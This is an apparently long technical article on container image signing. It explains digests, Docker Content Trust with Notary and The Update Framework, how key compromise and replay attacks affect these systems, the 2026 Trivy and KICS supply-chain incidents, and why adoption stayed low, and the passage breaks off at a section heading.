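# Container Image Signing from Docker Content Trust to Cosign and Notation

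## What a container image is and what signing it proves

A container image packages a program with the libraries, settings and other files it needs, so that a computer can download and start it without further installation. The running copy is a container, a process that the operating system isolates from everything else on the machine. Much server software now runs this way. A company usually builds its own image on top of somebody else's, such as a Python runtime or a database, which it downloads from a public server. A signature on an image lets the receiver check who published it and that nobody has changed it since.

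Docker, the company that popularized containers, introduced image signing in 2015 as an opt-in feature called Docker Content Trust. Docker will shut down the service behind it on 8 December 2026 and directs the remaining users to two newer tools, Cosign and Notation. The three systems differ in how they manage keys and where they keep signatures. In all three, the signature ultimately covers a hash of the image, which determines most of what a signature can and cannot do.

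### Layers, manifests and registries

The files in an image come in layers. Docker's *What is an image?* describes a layer as a set of file system changes that add, remove or modify files. Docker's practice image, welcome-to-docker, has eight layers. The two largest hold a web server (9.7 MB) and the small operating system under it (7.66 MB), and the top layer holds the pages to display (1.6 MB). A developer who changes only the pages rebuilds only the top layer, and a server that already has the other seven doesn't have to download them again.

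The manifest is a small document with one entry for each layer of the image and one for a configuration file. Its format comes from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), a Linux Foundation project. *OCI Image and Distribution Spec 1.1* (Mitchell 2024) lists the OCI's specifications, which cover running containers, images and image distribution. In *OCI Content Descriptors*, the OCI requires each entry to give the content's type, its size in bytes and its digest.

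A digest is a cryptographic hash, nearly always SHA-256, which turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit number, written as 64 hexadecimal characters after the prefix "sha256:". Changing a single byte of the input gives a completely different number, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same number. The digest of an image is the digest of its manifest file. The manifest contains the digest of each layer, so changing any file in a layer changes that layer's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the image's digest.

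Many images come in several versions for different processors. For these, the publisher adds an index, a document that lists one manifest per platform. Docker's *Image digests* gives the example of a Python image whose index has the digest 6e05…d231. The index lists the manifest 94a0…ea1a for Intel and AMD machines and 7f1d…bc43 for ARM machines. A multi-platform image therefore has several correct digests, one for the index and one for each platform's manifest.

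Publishers upload all this to a registry, a server that stores and distributes images. Docker Hub is the best known. Docker created the registry interface, and the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Specification v1.0* (2021) made it a common standard, so a tool written for one registry can work with others. To fetch an image, a user names the registry, the repository within it (roughly, the folder for one application) and either a digest or a tag. A tag is a readable label such as "3.13" or "latest", and anyone allowed to upload to the repository can usually move it to another image. Publishers routinely do this for good reasons. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* gives the example of redis:3, a tag for a popular database, which pointed to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11.

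### One download, step by step

Suppose someone with an Intel laptop requests the Python image above by its tag, docs/dhi-python:3.13. The client, the program that downloads the image, sends the repository name and tag to the registry and receives a document. The client can hash the document, which gives 6e05…d231, but has nothing to compare the hash with. The registry may report a digest in its response header, but whoever controls the server controls both the header and the document.

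The document is an index. The client picks the entry for its own platform and requests the manifest 94a0…ea1a, the first download it can check. It compares the manifest's length with the size in the entry, computes SHA-256 over the bytes, and accepts the manifest only if the result equals the digest in the index. It then requests the configuration file and layers listed in the manifest, each by digest, and checks each one the same way. Finally, it unpacks the layers in order.

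The client verifies every link in this chain by comparing hashes, except the first, from the tag to a document. If the user requests the image by digest instead of by tag, the client verifies that link too, by hashing the document and comparing the result with the digest the user typed.

Software has to make these comparisons and act on the results, which early Docker did not fully do. Day's *Properly verify manifests and layer digests on pull*, a change to Docker's code, made the client check the manifest against the digest on the command line and cancel the download if they didn't match. Docker already hashed the layers, but it treated a mismatch as an error in an experimental signing feature. Day thought this left Docker open to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone between the client and the registry alters the traffic.

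### What a digest and a tag leave open

A thief could build an image called "payroll", hide a password stealer in it, upload it and post installation instructions that include the digest. Everyone who follows the instructions receives exactly the bytes that the digest identifies, so the hash comparisons correctly succeed. But the digest doesn't connect the image with any person or company. A tag such as payroll:2.1 proves even less, because it could point to one image on Monday and another on Tuesday.

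In its registry standard, the Open Container Initiative acknowledges the limits of checking an image's layers against its manifest. In one use case, a client fetches Ubuntu's "latest" image from an untrusted registry and checks each layer against the manifest, which came from the same registry. The check shows that the layers match the manifest, but a forger can easily pass it by writing a new manifest for new layers.

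According to the descriptor specification, a user can verify content from an insecure source if the digest itself arrived "in a secure manner". Signatures provide a secure way to deliver the digest.

### Public-key signatures, and why they stay outside the image

To sign an image, a publisher first generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. The signing program uses the private key *sk* and the image's digest *d* to compute a short value, the signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *d*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *d*, σ), which succeeds if σ was made with the matching private key from exactly this digest. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new digest. Verification does not establish who owns the key, since anyone can generate a pair and claim it is Docker's. Every signing system therefore also needs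 a way to tie a key to a name, and Docker Content Trust, Notation and Cosign each do this differently.

A container image cannot contain its own signature, because its digest covers every byte of the manifest. The manifest has no gap like the one in a signed PDF, where the signature covers everything except the space that holds it. If the publisher signs the digest *d* and writes the signature σ into the manifest, the digest changes to *d*′, but σ is still a signature on *d*. Signing *d*′ and inserting the new signature changes the digest again, to *d*″. Putting σ in a layer fails too, because it changes the layer's digest, which changes the manifest. To keep the digest the same in storage, the OCI rules require a registry to store a manifest in the exact bytes that the client sent, without filling in even an optional field afterwards.

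Image signatures are detached, meaning that each is stored in a separate object that identifies the image by its digest. Docker Content Trust kept these objects on a dedicated server. The newer tools store them in the registry next to the image. *Building towards OCI v1.1 support in cosign* (Dolitsky, 2023) explains that a client can find them there through a lookup function called the referrers API.

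Because a signature is detached from the image, a second party, such as a company's security team, can add its own signature months later without changing the image's digest. But somebody who copies the image to another registry may leave the signature behind, and a hostile registry can withhold it. The client can't distinguish an image whose signature is missing from one that was never signed.

### Which attacks a signature stops

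Large organizations often download images through a mirror, a local copy of a public registry. An attacker who controls the mirror can serve an altered image under a familiar tag, with a matching manifest. Signatures handle this case best because the attacker lacks the publisher's private key and can't produce a valid signature for the altered image. A client that requires one will reject the image. Pinning the digest, which means requesting the image by digest instead of by tag, gives the same protection without a signature.

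A stolen password gives an attacker the publisher's own access to the registry. On 22 April 2026, someone logged in to Docker Hub with valid credentials belonging to the security company Checkmarx and uploaded malicious versions of its scanner KICS. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that the attacker overwrote five existing tags and added two new ones. A signature helps here only if the signing key is stored somewhere the attacker has not reached. If the password and the key are on the same build server, an attacker who breaks into it gets both. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that in an earlier attack on the scanner Trivy, attackers tried to plant code meant to steal both Docker Hub passwords and GPG keys, a common kind of signing key.

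The Trivy attack of March 2026 also involved a moved tag. Attackers used the credentials of Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, to re-point "latest" to malicious content several times over four days, once after a first cleanup. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) concludes, "Mutable tags are not a security boundary." GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) states that users who had referred to Trivy images by digest were unaffected.

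A required signature protects against a malicious replacement in the same way it protects against the mirror. A subtler attack is to point the tag at a different but genuine image from the same publisher, such as a debugging build. If the signature covers only the digest, verification would still pass because the publisher did sign that image. The signature has to cover the tag and the digest together for verification to detect the switch.

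A valid signature on an image and its tag doesn't prove that the image is current, so an attacker can serve an old version as the latest one. If redis:3.2.10 had a security hole that 3.2.11 fixed, a malicious mirror could keep serving 3.2.10 under the tag redis:3. The signature would still be valid because the publisher once signed that image under that tag. To detect this, the client needs evidence of freshness, such as an expiry date or a version number that can only increase. The Update Framework, on which Docker Content Trust is based, adds this evidence to plain signatures, among other protections.

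A compromised build system is the hardest case for signing. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 went through the project's own release process. According to GitHub, the attacker pushed a change that made the build fetch malicious source files, switched off a validation step and attached the version tag. The project's automation then built the program and published it everywhere. If such automation also signs what it builds, the malicious image gets a genuine signature. GitHub's list of malicious digests includes an object labelled "0.69.4-signature", but GitHub does not say whether it verified.

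GitHub's commands for checking the older version 0.69.2 accept a signature from any workflow in Aqua Security's GitHub organization, so a signature from the hijacked pipeline could also have passed. GitHub then tells users to check the signing date, which distinguishes the good version, signed on 1 March, from anything signed during the attack on 19 March. The attacker pushed versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, however, straight to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials, so a client that required a signature from the GitHub pipeline would have had reason to reject them.

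Attestations, which are signed statements about how and from what source an image was built, narrow this gap somewhat. They helped with KICS, where Docker noticed within about half an hour that the image came from an unfamiliar source repository created one day before. They would probably have helped less with Trivy 0.69.4, which came from the right repository.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed particular bytes, not that the software is safe. Publishers often sign programs without knowing they contain flaws, and a criminal can sign malware with his own key. A user learns something from a signature only after deciding whose signature to expect and whether to trust that publisher.

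### Signing, verifying and refusing

Signing protects a running system only if three steps happen, and different people are responsible for them. The publisher signs the image. The receiver, or the receiver's software, verifies it by finding the signature, checking it against the digest and comparing the signer with the one it expected. Then something has to refuse the image if the check fails. A program that prints a warning and starts the container anyway does not protect the system. Docker now tells its users that "Signing images is only half the story" and that they must also enforce a rule that only signed images may run.

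Verifiers must also refuse unsigned images, because otherwise an attacker can leave out the signature instead of forging one. Enforcement therefore causes disruption that signing alone does not. An organization that refuses unsigned images cannot use any outside image whose publisher never signed it, even a harmless one, until it makes an exception or signs a copy itself.

In large installations, software makes the decision. That software is usually Kubernetes, an open-source system that deploys, scales and manages containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Google released it as open source in 2014, according to Kubernetes' *Overview*. A machine in the cluster can download an image to replace a failed container without anyone supervising. Each machine also decides separately when to download, so Kubernetes' *Images* warns that if a tag moves between downloads, the cluster can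 run old and new code at the same time. Some operators replace tags with digests using an admission controller, a component that inspects each request to the cluster before it takes effect. An admission controller can also verify signatures and reject images that fail.

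## Docker Content Trust and Notary v1, 2015 to 2018

Docker released Docker Content Trust with Docker 1.8 in August 2015. When a user set the environment variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1, the commands that upload, download, build from or start an image rejected any tag without a valid signature. In Data Center Knowledge's *Docker Content Trust Expected to Fix Docker Security Issues* (2015), Docker's security lead Diogo Mónica described the feature as simple to implement and difficult to compromise.

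The Docker client signed and checked images, and a separate service, Notary, stored the signatures. The rules about which keys exist and what each may sign came from The Update Framework (TUF), a design that assumes attackers will eventually steal some of the keys.

### Designing for stolen keys

TUF grew out of an updater for the anonymity network Tor. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined how existing update systems coped when an attacker obtained a signing key, and found that most had little or no defense. In August 2008, an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat used Red Hat's key to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program. Red Hat believed the key never left its special hardware, but it had no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the signed packages. The Fedora project,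 which had a similar break-in that month, sent out its replacement key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one.

Samuel and colleagues argued that an updater must authenticate the content of software and also detect what they call a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps replaying old responses. The updater must also verify that the files it receives belong together, because an attacker may combine a new version of one package with an old, vulnerable version of another, which Docker calls a mix-and-match attack.

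The remedy is to give these jobs to different keys and to protect each key more carefully the more damage its theft would do. Keys that sign something every day have to be on a connected server, where attackers can reach them, so they should have very little authority. A key that can replace all the others should be kept in a safe and rarely taken out.

### The five roles

TUF calls each job a role. Every role has its own key and signs its own small file of metadata about the images. The table takes its descriptions from Docker's *Understand the Notary service architecture* and its default lifetimes from the source code of Notary 0.6.1.

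| Role | What its key signs | Who holds the key | Default lifetime of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys for the root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles | Publisher, preferably offline | 10 years |
| Targets | The list of tags, each with the digest and size of its manifest | Publisher | 3 years |
| Delegation | A similar list, restricted to the tags that the role above it permits | A collaborator | No separate default |
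| Snapshot | The hashes and sizes of the current root, targets and delegation files | Publisher or Notary service | 3 years |
| Timestamp | The hash and size of the current snapshot file | Notary service | 14 days |

The timestamp file identifies one snapshot file, the snapshot file identifies one version of the targets file, and the targets file maps each tag to one digest. The root file lists the keys the client uses to check the signatures on the other files.

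Notary was less strict than this plan about expiry dates and signature thresholds. Samuel and colleagues recommended that the targets and snapshot files expire at about the time the publisher expects to release something new, which for an actively maintained image might be weeks. Notary set both files to expire after three years. They also recommended threshold signatures, in which a role needs valid signatures from at least *t* of its *n* keys, so that a thief with *t* − 1 keys cannot sign for the role. They thought even a small project could require two out of two for the root and targets roles, but Notary supported only *t* = 1.

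Publishers also kept the targets and snapshot keys together. Docker's early client code labelled both keys "tagging" and read the passphrase for both from the same setting. Samuel and colleagues had warned that keys stored together offer no more security than a single key.

### A signed push

Docker illustrates the first signed upload, or push, with a test image called docker/trusttest:latest. The client uploads the layers and manifest to the registry as it would without signing, then prints a line with the tag, the digest d02a…9418 and the manifest's size, 3,220 bytes. The signing code extracts these three values from the printed text and creates an entry for the targets file with the name "latest", the SHA-256 hash and the length.

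On the first push to a repository, the client creates a repository key (Docker's term for the targets and snapshot keys together), and also a root key if the computer doesn't already have one. It asks the publisher to choose a passphrase for each new key. The client then signs the files and uploads them to the Notary server, which for Docker Hub was notary.docker.io, a different machine from the registry. The publisher can use the same root key for later repositories, but each gets a new repository key.

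The Notary server first checks that the user has permission to publish to this repository. It then verifies the signatures and hashes in the uploaded files and looks for conflicts with the previous version. If these checks pass, it writes a new timestamp file and, if it manages the snapshot key, a new snapshot file. It sends the new files for signing to a second program, the Notary signer, which keeps the private keys encrypted in its own database. The signer decrypts the keys, signs the files and returns the signatures. The server then saves everything in its own database and reports to the client that the upload succeeded.

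Because of this split, an intruder on the server can request signatures during the break-in but can't copy the keys, so the keys are safe to use again once the operator has removed the intruder. A break-in at the signer is worse because the intruder may copy the keys, and the operator then has to replace them.

If a publisher ran "docker push docker/trusttest" without a tag, the early client uploaded the image as "latest" but did not sign it, and printed one line saying so. The registry then had a new "latest", while the signed list still had the old one. Users with Content Trust enabled continued to receive the old image, and everyone else received the new one. Docker presented this difference as useful because publishers could test unsigned versions before officially signing one.

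### A verified pull

When another user runs "docker pull docker/trusttest:latest" with Content Trust enabled, the client must find the digest the publisher signed for that tag before it requests anything from the registry.

1. The client downloads the timestamp file from the Notary server. It checks the signature, the expiry date, and that the version number is no lower than the last one it saw.
2. The timestamp contains the hash of the current snapshot. If the snapshot has changed, the client downloads it, compares the hash, and checks its signature, expiry date and version in the same way.
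3. The snapshot contains the hashes of the root, targets and delegation files. If the root file has changed, the client fetches the new one and starts again with the new keys. Otherwise it downloads and checks any other file that has changed.
4. The client looks up "latest" in the signed lists and finds d02a…9418. If it finds no entry, it stops and reports that no trust data is available.
5. It asks the registry for the image by this digest instead of by its tag. Docker compares the manifest with the digest, as in any download by digest, and then labels the local copy "latest".

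The signed list therefore determines which image the tag refers to, and the registry only supplies the bytes. In *Analysis of a rarely implemented security feature*, Elamin and Kierkels (2021) tested this by tampering with a manifest on their own registry. The client rejected it before downloading any layers.

Users who pulled an image by digest instead of by tag bypassed Notary, and Docker documents that such a pull always succeeds if the digest exists.

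### An old image with a valid signature

In the earlier example, an attacker keeps serving redis:3.2.10 after the publisher moves the redis:3 tag to the repaired 3.2.11. Suppose the publisher signed the old version on 1 March and the new one on 10 March, and Notary used its default lifetimes.

An attacker who controls only the registry cannot substitute another image, because the client asks for the digest of 3.2.11. The attacker can only refuse to deliver it. To succeed, the attacker must also answer the client's requests to Notary and replay the complete set of signed files from 1 March, in which every signature is genuine.

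A client that last pulled the image on 11 March has recorded higher version numbers, so it rejects the replayed files, and Docker's later client code adds a warning of "potential malicious behavior". But a client that last pulled on 5 March, or has never pulled the image, has nothing newer to compare them with, so only the expiry date protects it. The timestamp from 1 March is valid for 14 days, so the attack works until 15 March. After that, the client reports that the repository is out of date and refuses the download.

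If the attacker had saved a timestamp made just before the repair, the delay could have been longer, up to a maximum of 14 days. Samuel and colleagues note that an attacker can get around this limit by tampering with the clock on the victim's computer so that the timestamp doesn't appear to have expired.

### A stolen timestamp key

If the attacker also steals the timestamp key, they can sign a new timestamp whenever the old one expires, give it a high version number, and point it at the snapshot from 1 March. The timestamp passes every check. The client from 11 March still rejects the files because it also checks the snapshot's version number, which is too low. The client from 5 March accepts them until the snapshot or targets file expires. With Notary's defaults, that is three years after the publisher signed them, so the attacker can delay updates for up to three years instead of two weeks.

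Someone who steals only the timestamp key can't get the client to accept a new, malicious image. That would require a new entry in the targets file and a snapshot that includes the new targets file, and the timestamp key can't sign either one. Ritter, Kircanski and Curtis (2015) reached the same conclusion in *Docker Notary Application Penetration Test*, an audit for Docker. They found that the timestamp key alone permits a freeze attack, which can last only until the earliest expiry date among the other files, but not a malicious update.

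To recover, the publisher signs a new root file that lists a replacement timestamp key, but an attacker can withhold this file from clients. TUF therefore depends on expiry dates as well as key replacement, which is why Notary's long metadata lifetimes mattered.

Someone who breaks into the Notary server can do much the same without stealing anything, by having the signer sign false timestamps. Docker concedes that if the signer also has the snapshot key, the intruder can mix old and new files until the targets file expires.

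### When the publisher's own keys are stolen

Losing the targets key is more dangerous, but a thief can't use it alone. The thief also needs a fresh snapshot and timestamp, and permission to upload. According to Docker's analysis, a stolen targets key permits no attack until the thief also has the publisher's login for the Notary service. If the service manages the snapshot key, it then signs the snapshot and timestamp for the thief, who can publish malicious images.

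Docker made this arrangement standard. Until Docker Engine 1.11, the publisher's computer stored the snapshot key, according to Docker's *コンテントトラストにおける鍵の管理*, a Japanese edition of its key management guide. Moving the key to the service let several people sign images without sharing it. The change probably weakened security only slightly, because anyone who stole the targets key and its passphrase would usually have had the snapshot key too. Ritter and colleagues also thought that an attacker who obtained a user's keys could likely get into the user's Docker account.

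For most publishers, the five roles left an attacker three obstacles: a passphrase, a Docker password, and a root key that the publisher may not have moved offline. Publishers who had moved it could recover from the theft of any other key by signing a new root file. A thief with the root key could replace all the keys, including the root key. The publisher would then have to ask whoever ran the Notary service to undo the changes by hand.

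### The first download

All these checks begin with a root file that the client already trusts. A client that has never seen a repository has no such file, so Notary defaulted to trust on first use. It downloaded the root file over an encrypted connection, accepted the keys in it, and checked later root files against them. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, uses the same principle when it asks the user to accept a server's key on the first connection.

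In *Docker Content Trust (Notary)*, a discussion on Docker's forum, a user asked what would stop someone from putting a malicious image and a matching key in a repository he had never used before. He had understood that Content Trust was meant to make downloads safe even when the registry and the Notary server were not trustworthy. A respondent said that only someone with the account's password could upload a key, and that the client checked the server's HTTPS certificate. The respondent added that when a signing system requires people to import keys by hand, they "end up… not doing that."

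Both had a point. Trust on first use gave ordinary users some protection without extra work, since the client checks later downloads against the key it stored the first time. But on the first download, the signature is only as trustworthy as the Notary server and the publisher's password, which the user wanted to stop depending on. According to Docker's threat model, an intruder on the Notary server can deceive a client that has never seen the repository and has no key fixed in advance. Such clients are common in container systems, where a build machine that starts every job with an empty disk keeps no key from earlier downloads.

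Notary offered a stricter alternative to trust on first use, called pinning. An administrator could write the expected key or certificate for a repository into a configuration file and copy the file to every machine. According to the *Notary Trust Pinning Design*, Notary first looked for keys it had already accepted for the repository. If it had none, it tried a certificate pinned to that repository, then a certificate authority (an organization that vouches for keys) pinned to a group of repositories. It used trust on first use only as a last step, which the administrator could turn off.

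Most Docker users couldn't easily benefit from this, because the ordinary Docker client didn't read these settings. Its later source code still passes Notary an empty pinning configuration, so trust on first use still applies. Docker at one time documented a separate setting for its daemon, the background program that runs containers. Administrators could use it to list the permitted root keys for each repository and set the enforcement mode to disabled, permissive or enforced.

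### Losing the root key

To replace a root key, a publisher had to sign the new root file with the old key so that clients could follow the change. A publisher who had lost the old key in a disk failure or forgotten its passphrase couldn't do this.

In the documentation for version 1.11, Docker told publishers who had lost keys to contact its support staff, who would reset the repository so the publisher could start again with new keys. But every computer that had pulled a signed image still stored the old root key and rejected the new one, with the message "could not validate the path to a trusted root". Each user had to fix this manually, and the publisher of a popular image had no practical way to reach them all.

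Later versions of the client gave a more alarming message after such a reset. The warning, as Docker lists it, begins with "potential malicious behavior", the same words the client uses when someone replays old files. The client can't do much better, because it can't distinguish a publisher who has lost a key from an attacker who never had it. Both present a new root file that the old key hasn't signed. Users who learn to ignore the warning when a publisher loses a key therefore lose its protection against attackers.

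Docker advised publishers to keep the root key offline and back it up. It also added support for storing the key on a YubiKey, a hardware device. Publishers needed the root key only to create new repositories and replace other keys, so they might not notice its loss for years. A related weakness appeared in 2025, when certificates for Docker's own images expired and clients didn't refresh their stored copies.

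### What the auditors found in 2015

Docker hired the security company NCC Group to examine Notary shortly before the release. Three consultants worked on it from 27 to 31 July 2015, mostly by reading the source code. They reported eight problems: two of high severity, four low and two informational.

The first serious problem was that Notary decided how to verify each signature from an attached label naming its algorithm, which an attacker could change. If Notary then read the bytes of an RSA public key as a key for a different algorithm, Ed25519, the result would be a weak key, and the attacker might be able to calculate the matching private key and forge signatures. During the audit, Docker added checks so that each verification function accepted only keys of its own type.

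The second was that the code didn't check whether the root file had expired, despite a code comment describing that check. Suppose an attacker stole the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, and the publisher noticed and signed a new root file with replacements. The attacker could keep sending clients files that referred to the old root, even after it had expired, and could avoid notice by passing on the publisher's real updates with malware added. Docker pointed out that in its own service the root key expired on the same date as the root file, and the client did check the key's expiry. Docker added the missing check anyway.

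One low-severity finding was a second way to exploit a stolen timestamp key. A thief could sign a timestamp with the highest version number the software could handle, 2,147,483,647. Clients would store this number and then reject every legitimate timestamp as outdated. They would also stop without checking for a new root file, so replacing the key wouldn't help, and even a brief theft could block updates permanently. Docker removed the code that made clients stop early.

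The auditors also found that the Notary signer didn't authenticate requests, so anyone who could reach it over the network could have it sign data with any of its keys. They rated the problem low only because Docker kept the signer behind a firewall and planned to add authentication. Docker added it, but in the version that Elamin and Kierkels installed more than five years later, the signer accepted any program with a certificate from the certificate authority it trusted, and an operator couldn't configure it to accept requests only from the Notary server.

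These findings did not undermine the design of TUF. The two serious faults were in the code, and Docker corrected both within the week. But the audit was short for such a complicated system, and Ritter and colleagues said they could not review it exhaustively. They looked least at how users interact with the client, where Docker later found the most to repair.

### The "docker trust" commands

Signing an image was fairly simple for one person, because the ordinary push command did it. Signing as a team required the separate "notary" program, which followed TUF closely and did not implement Docker's conventions. Docker admitted in a design document for new commands that its use of Notary "leaks a number of abstractions that make content trust confusing".

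One such convention was a delegation named targets/releases. When a client looked up a tag, it checked only this delegation and the main targets list. To let someone sign, an administrator therefore had to add their key both to a delegation for them or their team and to targets/releases. If the administrator forgot to add the key to targets/releases, clients would ignore that person's signatures.

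Docker's design document compares the old and new procedures for having a company's quality assurance team approve an image. Under the old one, the administrator downloaded the notary program, created the signing data for the repository, moved the snapshot key to the server, and added the team's keys to targets/qa and then to targets/releases. The administrator had to re-enter the Docker password for several of these steps because the notary program didn't read Docker's saved login. A team member then also downloaded the program, imported a private key, set the environment variable and pushed the image.

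The new commands reduce the process from nine steps to three. The administrator runs "docker trust signer add" once, and Docker handles the administrator's remaining steps automatically. The team member loads a key with "docker trust key load" and signs with "docker trust sign". Docker also added commands to show who had signed a tag and to withdraw a signature.

The document proposed more than Docker delivered. It included commands for pinning keys and for switching off trust on first use, which would have addressed the complaint on the forum. The later client's empty pinning configuration suggests that Docker never implemented them. Replacing a root key still required the notary program when Elamin and Kierkels tried it in 2021. They found that TUF, Notary and Docker used slightly different terms for the same things, which made it easy to get lost when moving between their instructions.

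Easier delegation also made it easier for many repositories to trust the same key. SignPath, a company that sells signing services, objects that a single stolen delegation key endangers every repository that accepts it. TUF limits the damage only if administrators give different people different keys and restrict what each may sign. By default, the commands let a new signer sign any tag in the repository.

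### A new home for Notary and TUF

In June 2017, supporters of Notary and TUF presented both projects to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes. CNCF's *Notary & TUF Proposal* describes Notary as the de facto standard for signing images, in use at Docker, the registry Quay, VMware and others. The foundation accepted both projects on 24 October 2017. Docker's *What is Notary and why is it important to CNCF?* (2017) says they were the foundation's first security projects. It also reports that, outside container distribution, Cloudflare used Notary in a tool that gives containers their identities and Kolide used it to protect software updates.

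In its announcement, CNCF (2017) praised Notary for protecting image updates "even in the face of a registry compromise". This is accurate for a client that already has the publisher's root key, because an intruder in the registry can't change what a signed tag refers to. The claim doesn't cover a break-in at the Notary server, which would let an intruder delay updates for any client and completely deceive new ones.

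Elamin and Kierkels report that the German security company Cure53 examined both projects in 2018 and found four issues of limited severity. Notary's April 2018 release was still the latest when the two students wrote their report in January 2021.

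## Why few people signed or checked images with Docker Content Trust

Few people used Content Trust, even after the "docker trust" commands made signing easier. A count of signed tags, a count of downloads and two small surveys all give low figures, though each measures something different.

The reasons are less certain than the figures, because most explanations come from people who built the system or tried to deploy it. The one large study that can test some of these explanations covered only publishers.

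### Signed tags on Docker Hub

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest count. It compares Docker Hub with Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages) and Hugging Face (machine learning models).

For Docker Hub, the researchers started with a public index of 1,001,771 repositories. To follow changes over time, they kept only those with at least five tags from 2015 to 2023, which left 91,719 repositories with 9.52 million tags. They then ran `docker trust inspect` to find which tags were signed.

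Over the whole period, 2.5% of the tags were signed. The share was only 1.0% in 2023, which lowers the average because more than half of all the tags (5 million) date from that year. Excluding 2023 leaves about 4% for the earlier years.

The five-tag rule removed more than 90% of the repositories. Many of them were probably abandoned experiments whose owners never signed anything, so the share for all of Docker Hub may be even lower. But the rule also removed any repository whose owner keeps moving a single "latest" tag, however popular the image.

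Schorlemmer and colleagues rated 100% of Docker Hub's signatures as valid, against 72.9% on Maven Central and 48.4% on PyPI in 2023. Part of the difference is due to Docker's tool. The Docker client creates the signature and the Notary server checks it, so a publisher can't upload a faulty one. On Maven Central and PyPI, publishers signed with PGP, a general-purpose encryption tool, and had to distribute their public keys themselves. Nearly all the failures there came from problems with those keys, such as keys that had expired or couldn't be found.

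The rest of the difference comes from how the signatures were measured. On Docker Hub, the researchers could detect only whether a signature was present, and they counted every signature they found as good. They couldn't test separately for expired or revoked keys. The 100% figure is good evidence that Docker's tool prevented common mistakes, but it doesn't show that every signature would have passed verification on a user's computer.

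The study's figures also include only Content Trust signatures. Publishers could already sign Docker Hub images with Cosign, and any who had switched to it were counted as not signing. This may partly explain the low figure for 2023, but the study gives no way to estimate how many publishers had switched.

### Downloads that checked a signature

Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image pulls from Docker Hub used Content Trust, but did not explain how it counted these pulls. The figure dates from July 2025, when Docker was about to retire the feature and use had already fallen, so the share was probably higher in earlier years.

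This percentage can't be compared directly with the share of signed tags. Suppose a registry has 100 tags, and only the publisher of a popular database signs. Users pull the database 9,901 times and each of the other 99 tags once, for a total of 10,000 pulls. Only 1% of the tags are signed, but 99% of the pulls fetch a signed image. If five of the database pulls come from users with Content Trust enabled, 0.05% of all pulls check the signature.

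Justin Cormack of Docker wrote in a 2019 note, *Towards Notary 2.0*, that Docker signed most of its official images, the curated set that many other images build on. Few other publishers signed theirs, and few users checked signatures. Most people who pulled an official image in those years therefore probably received a signed one, but their client didn't check the signature.

In late 2019, Amazon Web Services (AWS) surveyed 68 container users among its customers, and 89% said they did not sign their images. The figure was the same in AWS's second survey, which 156 people completed in 2020. The remaining 11% is well above the share of signed tags on Docker Hub, but the surveys also cover private images, and a respondent who signs one image counts as much as one who signs them all. People who volunteer for a security survey may also care more about security than most.

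### A default that never changed

In August 2015, Docker's security lead, Diogo Mónica, told eWeek that Docker planned to turn Content Trust on by default after a period of real-world use (Kerner 2015, *Docker 1.8 Improves Container Security With Content Trust*). Docker never did so, and its documentation still describes the feature as disabled by default, a few months before the service closes.

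Wei, Ramkumar and colleagues, who were designing a rival system, argued in *A Scalable, Trustworthy Infrastructure for Collaborative Container Repositories* (2018) that this default and complicated key management limited the feature's usefulness. Their point about the default is stronger than their point about key management, because they counted the regular re-signing of timestamps as a complication although the Notary service did it automatically.

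Enabling Content Trust would have broken a great many builds. A client with it enabled refuses every unsigned tag, and in 2023, 99 of every 100 new tags in the study's sample were unsigned. The share of downloads affected would have been smaller, because popular official images were signed. Since so few publishers signed their images, users had little reason to enable the check, which in turn gave publishers little reason to sign.

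Maven Central avoided this deadlock by making signatures mandatory in 2005. From 2015 to 2023, 94.1% of its files were signed, compared with 1.2% on PyPI. Both registries used PGP, so the difficulty of the tool can't explain the gap. This comparison is the best evidence that signing stayed rare under Content Trust because it was optional.

A signing requirement doesn't ensure that people sign properly, however, and about a quarter of Maven Central's signatures in 2023 failed verification. It also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the signatures, and Schorlemmer and colleagues did not measure how many Java developers do.

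### Keys on a build server

Cormack called key management a particular weakness because Notary required many keys and worked poorly with continuous integration, in which a server builds and uploads a new image whenever a developer changes the code. No one is at that server to type a passphrase. Docker let publishers supply passphrases through environment variables, but this put the key and its passphrase on the same machine.

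Companies often solve this problem with a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Cloud providers rent out these modules, but Cormack's note lists poor integration with them as another gap. He thought the "docker trust" commands had improved the signing procedure but had not made keys easier to manage or faults easier to diagnose.

Elamin and Kierkels, the two Amsterdam students who deployed Notary in 2021, had similar trouble. Every new system that uploaded images needed its own delegation and keys, and someone with access to the repository's other keys had to set them up. As far as the students knew, Docker was the only image-building program that supported Notary, so teams using another program had to add a separate signing step.

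The students also practiced recovering from a stolen signing key. When they removed the key, Docker warned that the image would become "unpullable", and clients with Content Trust enabled then refused to pull it. Adding a new signer wasn't enough to fix this. They first had to run "notary witness", a command in the separate Notary program that re-signs the existing list of tags with the new key, and then sign the image itself. A company in this position couldn't have deployed the image until someone found these steps.

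The Docker Hub data suggest that such problems more often kept publishers from starting to sign than made them stop. Once a repository had one signed tag, later tags had an 88.3% chance of being signed, compared with 2.47% for all tags. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the first signature is the hardest. If the daily work with keys had driven many publishers away, the 88.3% figure should have been lower.

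But publishers who sign once are not typical. They may be unusually careful or have an automated build that signs everything. A few repositories with thousands of tags could also raise the figure considerably. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other publishers would have signed if starting had been easier.

### A second server to run

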